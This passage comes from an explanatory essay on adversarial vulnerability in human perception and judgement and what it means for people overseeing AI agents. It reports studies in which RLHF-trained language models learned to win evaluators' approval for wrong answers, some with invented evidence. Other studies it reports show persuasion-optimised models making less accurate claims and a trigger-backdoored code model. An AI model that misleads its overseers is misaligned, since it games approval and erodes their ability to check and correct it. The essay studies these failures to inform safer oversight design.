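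**Eye movements and uneven resolution.** Vision blurs away from the centre of gaze and the eyes jump several times a second, so the brain receives a series of differently blurred versions of a scene. A perturbation might have to work in all of them. Pramod and Deza (2026), in *Foveation*, review experiments in which networks became more robust when researchers imitated this, for example by simulating several glances at a picture. They describe the idea that uneven resolution protects people as a hypothesis that needs more research. The 2023 experiment barely tests it, because the pictures were only about 6 degrees wide and nearly all of each one fell within sharp central vision. Eye movements gave no obvious protection in that experiment, although 800 ms was enough for several glances, since the eyes typically rest on one spot for about 200 ms.

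**Processing in the retina.** Neighbouring cells in the retina share electrical current through links called gap junctions, which smooths the image. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed a simulation of this smoothing in front of three ordinary networks. Under a multi-step attack, ResNet-50 was 48% accurate with this filter and about 10% accurate with simpler filters such as JPEG compression. But the advantage vanished if gradients could pass through the filter during training. This suggests that the filter worked at least partly by hiding useful information from the attacker, which isn't the same as making the network robust. Attackers can't get gradients from real retinas either, so people may be hard to attack for the same reason.

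**Noisy neurons.** A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one presentation to the next. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that adding such variation makes both visual and auditory networks harder to fool. The responses to a clean input and its altered copy then overlap, so the rest of the network is less able to distinguish them. There is a tradeoff, however, between performance on altered and clean inputs.

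**Richer experience.** People learn to see in a moving, three-dimensional world that they also touch and hear, whereas networks usually learn from still photographs that someone chose to take. Veerabadran and colleagues list this among the main differences between people and machines. The explanation sounds plausible, but none of the experiments here varied how people learned to see, and researchers can't raise a child on still photographs to test it.

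### Two readings of the same result

Elsayed and colleagues gave two possible explanations for why their perturbations generally didn't fool unhurried viewers. People may be robust when they have enough time, perhaps because of feedback in the brain. Or they may still be highly vulnerable to perturbations that one-way networks can't be used to find, because those networks differ too much from the brain.

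The later experiments somewhat favour the second explanation. Replacing the ordinary guide network with an adversarially trained one, at the same budget, raised disruption from almost none to 90%, so the earlier attacks failed partly because of the guide. But the changes in these experiments were large enough to redraw an animal. For changes too small to do that, either explanation could be right.

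The experiment that could separate them is the one Guo and colleagues ran on the monkey, with people's answers in place of firing rates. They propose it themselves, in a single sentence. One version might go like this:

1. Choose a budget too small to change what a photograph shows, such as an L2 length of 4. Check this with a separate group of people who see the original next to the altered copy.
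2. Design perturbations with the best available model, and show the pictures to people with no time limit. Mix in unaltered pictures and pictures with flipped perturbations.
3. Retrain the model on their answers, design perturbations for new photographs, and repeat.

If people are vulnerable and the earlier guides were poor, the error rate should climb from round to round, as the monkey's responses did. If people are robust, the error rate should stay close to the rate for the flipped perturbations, even as the model gets better at predicting people's answers.

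The second outcome would be harder to interpret, because the model might have stopped improving. To check for that, the experimenters could run the same procedure on a network, with the same number of equally noisy answers, and then attack it directly to see how many weaknesses the procedure had missed. The simulation in the 2025 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues was a check of this kind. If the procedure found most of the network's weaknesses but hardly any in people, that would be real evidence of human robustness, which a failed transfer attack cannot provide.

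The study of ambiguous digits collected more answers online than the monkey experiment's roughly 100,000 samples, so the amount of data isn't an obvious obstacle. But an experiment on people would probably need many more trials, because pressing a button reveals much less than the firing rates of 21 sites. Pooling answers from hundreds of people would find only the weaknesses they share. To look for those of a single person, that person would have to provide most of the answers, and 100,000 answers at three seconds each would take 83 hours.

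## What human vulnerability would imply for human overseers

Elsayed and colleagues suggested that if adversarial examples can fool the brain, security researchers should perhaps design systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are not robust. They meant machine-learning parts, but in many AI systems one of the parts is a person. An AI agent proposes an action, such as a payment or a change to a program, and the system carries it out only if a human overseer approves. The suggestion applies to the overseer at least as well, because engineers can replace a fragile network with a more robust one but can't do the same with human judgement.

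Nobody has shown conclusively that small changes to ordinary photographs can fool people who have time to look, but designers don't need to wait for proof before planning for this weakness. A system that depends entirely on a human overseer is safe only if people are robust, and nobody has shown that they are.

A secure design limits the harm that one mistaken approval can do. For example, it might let the agent spend only small sums, make its actions easy to reverse, or require a separate check before anything permanent happens. If the overseer lets through 10% of harmful actions and an automatic check also lets through 10%, only 1% get past both, provided their failures are independent. But actions that someone has optimised to look harmless may deceive both, and then up to 10% get through. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in AI-assisted decisions, argues that researchers should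 measure robustness for the person and the AI together, because people's reactions change what an attack can achieve.

### Pictures, text and code

The literal worry is that overseers will misperceive images or video. People label photographs for training, look at screenshots of what an agent did, and compare the output of image generators. The vision experiments apply fairly directly to these tasks, though they used only still pictures. The effect could be weaker in video because the viewer sees an object from more sides, or stronger because an attacker has more frames to alter.

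An attacker who controls the whole picture rarely needs a small perturbation, because an image generator can produce a convincing picture of an event that never happened. Small changes matter more when the overseer can compare the picture with an original, or when the attacker can alter a camera's output only slightly. Small changes could also matter when people choose the better of two generated pictures, a task that resembles the paired tests by Veerabadran and colleagues. They say it is an open question whether a perturbation could make a politician's face look more trustworthy.

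The broader worry is that optimisation will produce text, code or arguments that overseers misjudge. The vision experiments can't establish this, because a reader can stop, go back and look things up, whereas a viewer can't inspect how their own visual system arrived at "cat". Text also has no useful equivalent of the L2 norm, since an edit as small as adding "not" can reverse the right answer.

Evidence for the broader worry therefore needs a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the reader's impression, such as a set of tests that a program must pass. People miss some errors anyway, so the evidence also needs to compare how often they miss them in equally wrong outputs from before and after the optimisation.

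### Steering people's choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, applied the logic of a transfer attack to human decisions. They trained one network to predict people's choices in a simple game from records of normal play. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first, and tested the adversary on new people.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes earned a reward. The adversary decided which choices to reward on each round, aiming to make people prefer a target square. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't just give the target more. The 157 participants chose the target 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might suggest 50%. In simulations, the network that imitated people chose it 76.4% of the time.

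Another game asked people to press a key for a common symbol and not press it for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and got no feedback on each person's performance. The adversary raised the average number of errors in 350 rounds from 9.5 to 11.7.

In the last game, people decided how much money to entrust to the adversary over ten rounds, and the adversary decided how much to repay. One version, trained to maximise its own earnings, made significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. Another, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap, so the technique can also serve a cooperative goal.

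Only the key-pressing game measured clear mistakes, and the adversary caused about two extra errors per person. In the first game, neither square was the right answer, and players could learn about the squares only by trying them. Still, the experiments show that a model fitted to one group of people can be used to steer another group under a strict budget. The model has to fit, as in the vision experiments. An adversary designed for a standard learning algorithm got the network that imitated people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

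This kind of steering might also be detectable. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, replaces the predictive network with a much smaller, interpretable one and uses it to audit reward schedules for covert influence.

### Models trained on human approval

The best evidence about overseers comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate sample answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

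*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to spot. A model did two tasks with known right answers. In one, it read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Correct judgements earned higher pay, and none of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

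For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model based on ratings of similar arguments and another based on people's preferences between general chatbot answers. They had too few ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. They chose this reward because students in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with the students' judgements (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' judgements correlated with each other (0.63).

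| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

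The models' actual accuracy barely rose. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it is the relevant comparison for the broader worry. In the first row, people making a yes-or-no judgement ended up doing worse than chance.

Readers and students tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. Readers used the full three minutes both times, while students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them. After training, the model's wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the students' tests.

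Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the reward caused the misleading errors, since optimisation alone didn't have the same effect.

The result makes approval weaker evidence that a program is correct. Suppose half of all programs are wrong and students approve 80% of the correct ones. At the rates in the table, 27% of approved programs would be wrong before training and 37% after it.

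The models were small and much weaker than current ones, and the evaluators worked under tight time limits. A stronger model might make fewer errors, or its errors might be harder for evaluators to detect. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

### Persuasion and missed errors

Optimising for influence can also make a model's claims less accurate. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after, on a 100-point scale. In some conditions, a second model predicted which of several draft replies would change the person's mind most, and the system sent that one. With open-source models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage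 points. With commercial models, it moved opinions by only about 0.6 points more.

The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and technique would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. With that combination, 29.7% of the model's factual claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. A month after conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

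A change of political opinion isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures don't measure error rates. The false claims may not have caused the changes either. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. They also doubt that people outside a paid survey would have long, fact-filled political conversations. This doubt applies less to overseers, who read an AI system's reports as part of their job.

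People may also trust a model more because it agrees with them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments on models that tend to agree with their users. People who talked to such models became more certain of their views, trusted the models more and rated them as less biased. An overseer who asks a model to confirm a first impression may therefore become more confident without having checked anything.

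Experts miss many errors even when nobody has optimised the errors to escape notice. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. Researchers deliberately made some of its ratings wrong, then had experts review them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The catch rate rose from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four.

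The experts often spotted a problem without changing their own rating. They changed it in 21% of the cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than in the 17% of cases where it was right.

### Ratings as a black-box attack

RLHF resembles a black-box attack on the people who give the ratings, and a wrong answer that raters approve is the counterpart of an adversarial example. The training procedure has no access to the raters' brains, but it produces many outputs and makes those like the high-scoring ones more common. The reward model has the same role as the guide network in the vision experiments. The procedure optimises against it, and some of what works on it also works on people.

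RLHF can produce outputs that mislead human evaluators without anyone intending it. An image attack is optimized to cause an error, whereas RLHF optimizes for approval, which a model can also get by being right. Misleading outputs become a problem when looking right is easier to learn than being right. Training on true correctness removes most of the incentive to mislead, which is consistent with what Wen and colleagues found.

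The analogy also fails because RLHF has no fixed perturbation budget. A model can write any answer, and there is usually no original that the answer must stay close to. The inevitability theorems therefore don't apply, though the extra freedom helps the attacker.

Other differences help the rater, who can take an hour, run a program, look up a quotation or ask a colleague. Many answers are also easier to verify than to produce. The programming problems came with an average of 34 tests, and a program that passes a student's three simple tests may fail several of the supplied ones. A person looking at an altered photograph of a dog can't make a similar check without the original photograph or access to the dog.

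These advantages help only if the system gives raters the time and tools to use them. Even then, raters can't verify some judgements this way. For example, a test suite can't settle whether a proposed policy is fair.

### Adding reviewers

A natural safeguard is to ask more people and follow the majority. If n people (an odd number) judge independently and each goes wrong with probability p, the majority goes wrong with probability

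Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The result depends mainly on whether p is above or below one half.

The table uses Veerabadran and colleagues' 52% lean when the changes were smallest and their 13.5% error rate on cats and dogs when the changes were much larger.

| Number of reviewers | Each leans the wrong way 52% of the time | Each errs 13.5% of the time |
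| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 52% | 13.5% |
| 11 | 55% | 0.15% |
| 101 | 66% | practically 0% |
| 1,001 | 90% | practically 0% |

In the middle column, everyone shares the same slight lean, so adding reviewers makes a vote almost certain to go that way. The individual effect is larger in the last column, but people's mistakes there are unrelated, so a vote almost eliminates them.

The 52% case assumes that reviewers have no other reason to prefer either picture. Suppose instead that one picture is really better, and that 60% of people would choose it without the perturbation. In the model of perceptual choice used earlier for the omelettes, the perturbation lowers this to about 58%. A majority of 101 people would then choose correctly 95% of the time, instead of 98%. A shared bias of this size can decide between two outputs of nearly equal quality, but it can't easily make reviewers prefer a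 bad output to a clearly better one.

Both columns also assume that every picture has the same effect. If 4% of pairs swayed everyone and answers on the rest were coin flips, the average would still be 52%, but the majority would be wrong on 52% of pairs, however many people voted. Veerabadran and colleagues found no clear sign that a few unusual pictures drove their effect, so the assumption of an equal effect fits their results better.

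In the 13.5% case, majority voting would help much less if some pictures fooled viewers far more often than others. Suppose 10% of the pictures fool nine viewers in ten, and the rest fool one in twenty. The average error rate is still 13.5%, but a majority vote of 11 viewers gets about 10% of the pictures wrong, compared with 0.15% if all the pictures were equally likely to fool viewers.

Real errors cluster like this, at least when people check facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time. If all sentences were equally hard, the majority of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time, so some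 sentences evidently misled most of the people who read them.

Veerabadran and colleagues also found pictures that swayed separate groups of people in the same way. They warn that an influence too weak to matter for one person can be reliable across a population. Most labellers also misread some tiny CIFAR-10 photographs in the same way.

In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the model raised error rates for 71% and 76% of evaluators under the two question-answering rewards, and for 90% of those judging programs, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Similarly, in the persuasion study, giving the models information about each person added less than half a point on average. This suggests that the persuasion mostly didn't depend on who the person was, though a model with better personal information might be more persuasive.

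Shared weaknesses are especially relevant to RLHF. A reward model learns from many people's ratings, so their unrelated mistakes tend to cancel out, while the mistakes they have in common remain. Training against that model then rewards these shared mistakes, which extra reviewers are least able to catch.

In the first row of the earlier table, individual evaluators approved 41% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. If every wrong answer were equally convincing and 11 people judged each one independently, the majority would approve 27% before training and 85% after, so voting would reduce these errors before training but increase them afterward.

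### Human values and human judges

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has raised the more general worry that human values may themselves have adversarial examples. People's sense of what is good has to work in the situations they normally meet. An AI system that searches for whatever people will endorse might find situations or arguments far outside that range that lead people to sincerely approve of something terrible. Asking people to label more of these cases, as in adversarial training, may not help, because the labels come from the same judgement that is in doubt.

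The perception experiments only weakly support this worry. They showed that people slightly favored one of two omelette images over the other, not that an overseer could be led to endorse a catastrophe. The RLHF experiments are more relevant, but in those the researchers could look up the right answer.

It isn't clear what would count as people being wrong about their values. Jain and colleagues write that on matters of human preference, people are by definition more accurate than AI. Taken strictly, this means people can't be misled about their values, just as a viewer can't be fooled if their own answers define the truth. Dai's worry requires another standard, such as what people would still endorse after long and well-informed reflection. That standard makes sense but is hard to apply, because nobody can carry out the reflection to find out what people would endorse.

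One reply to Dai is that people don't rely only on snap judgements in new situations. They also reconsider, experiment and argue with each other, which corrects many first impressions. This is a good reply when a society has years to decide, but it is less reassuring when a rater has three minutes per answer or when the arguments are produced by optimisation.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) treats the quality of human judges as something to measure and improve. If AI systems learn what people want by asking them, biases and lapses in the answers matter. Researchers can study these flaws before the most capable systems exist by having people stand in for the machines. For example, two people might argue opposite sides of a question in front of a third, who acts as judge, while experimenters count how often the judge reaches the right answer. Irving and Askell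 want to find out how good people are at judging, whether tests can identify the best judges, and whether training makes people better.

Irving and Askell disagree with Dai less than it seems. They don't assume that people are good enough judges, and Dai doesn't deny that people can improve. The harder disagreement is about how much such experiments can reveal, since they can test judges only against arguments that today's people and models can produce, and Dai is concerned about much stronger ones.

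### Time, variety and machine help

More time should help when reviewers can use it to check something. In the question-answering task, evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which take most people around 15 minutes to read. The answer key came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so careful readers can get these questions right. But those readers hadn't seen the trained model's arguments, and Wen and colleagues didn't test whether evaluators with more time would resist them.

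For programs, a few extra seconds and tests made no visible difference, probably because the kind of test students tended to write didn't catch the trained models' errors. For images, longer viewing barely weakened the effect of the strongest perturbations. Extra time is most useful when overseers have a source or tool that the output hasn't already been optimised against.

How a system uses reviewers' doubts may matter as much as how much time it gives reviewers. The experts in *EduPanel* often noticed a problem but didn't change their rating. A system could treat any serious objection as a reason to stop, even if the reviewer doesn't change the rating. Jain and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied less on bad AI advice when they had to make their own decision first.

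The voting rule matters for the same reason. If each expert independently catches 44% of errors, a majority vote of three catches only 41%. Rejecting an output whenever at least one of the three experts objects would catch 82% of errors, but it would also reject 27% of correct outputs, so this rule suits rare, high-stakes decisions better than routine ones.

Varied reviewers help to the extent that they make different mistakes. Hiring people with different backgrounds may achieve this, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different ability. A weakness that most people share would also remain. The mistakes of people and machines may differ more. In the fact-checking study, an AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, well above the human majority. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3%. Using the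 human majority for those sentences and the AI for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then gave people different kinds of help from the same AI. Only a list of search results and quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved individual accuracy on those 280 sentences, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

Showing the reasoning and verdict as well made people much more accurate when the AI was right, up to 86%. When the AI was wrong, they did worse than people without help. Showing them one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" avoided this harm but didn't improve accuracy.

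With the quotations and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain some of that gain, because these ratings came later from a pool that included earlier participants. In a still later round, unassisted individuals were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%, and the combined system reached 90.3% without assistance. This is encouraging for Irving and Askell's idea that judges can improve, though the people who kept taking part may also have been the better judges.

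By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. Assistance that helps beginners can evidently hinder experienced reviewers, so developers would have to keep testing it.

The AI in that study was sometimes wrong, but nobody had trained it to win the reviewers' approval. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on helping reviewers hasn't tested its methods on subtle, misleading errors. They tried one automatic method, a detector based on a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the models trained for human approval.
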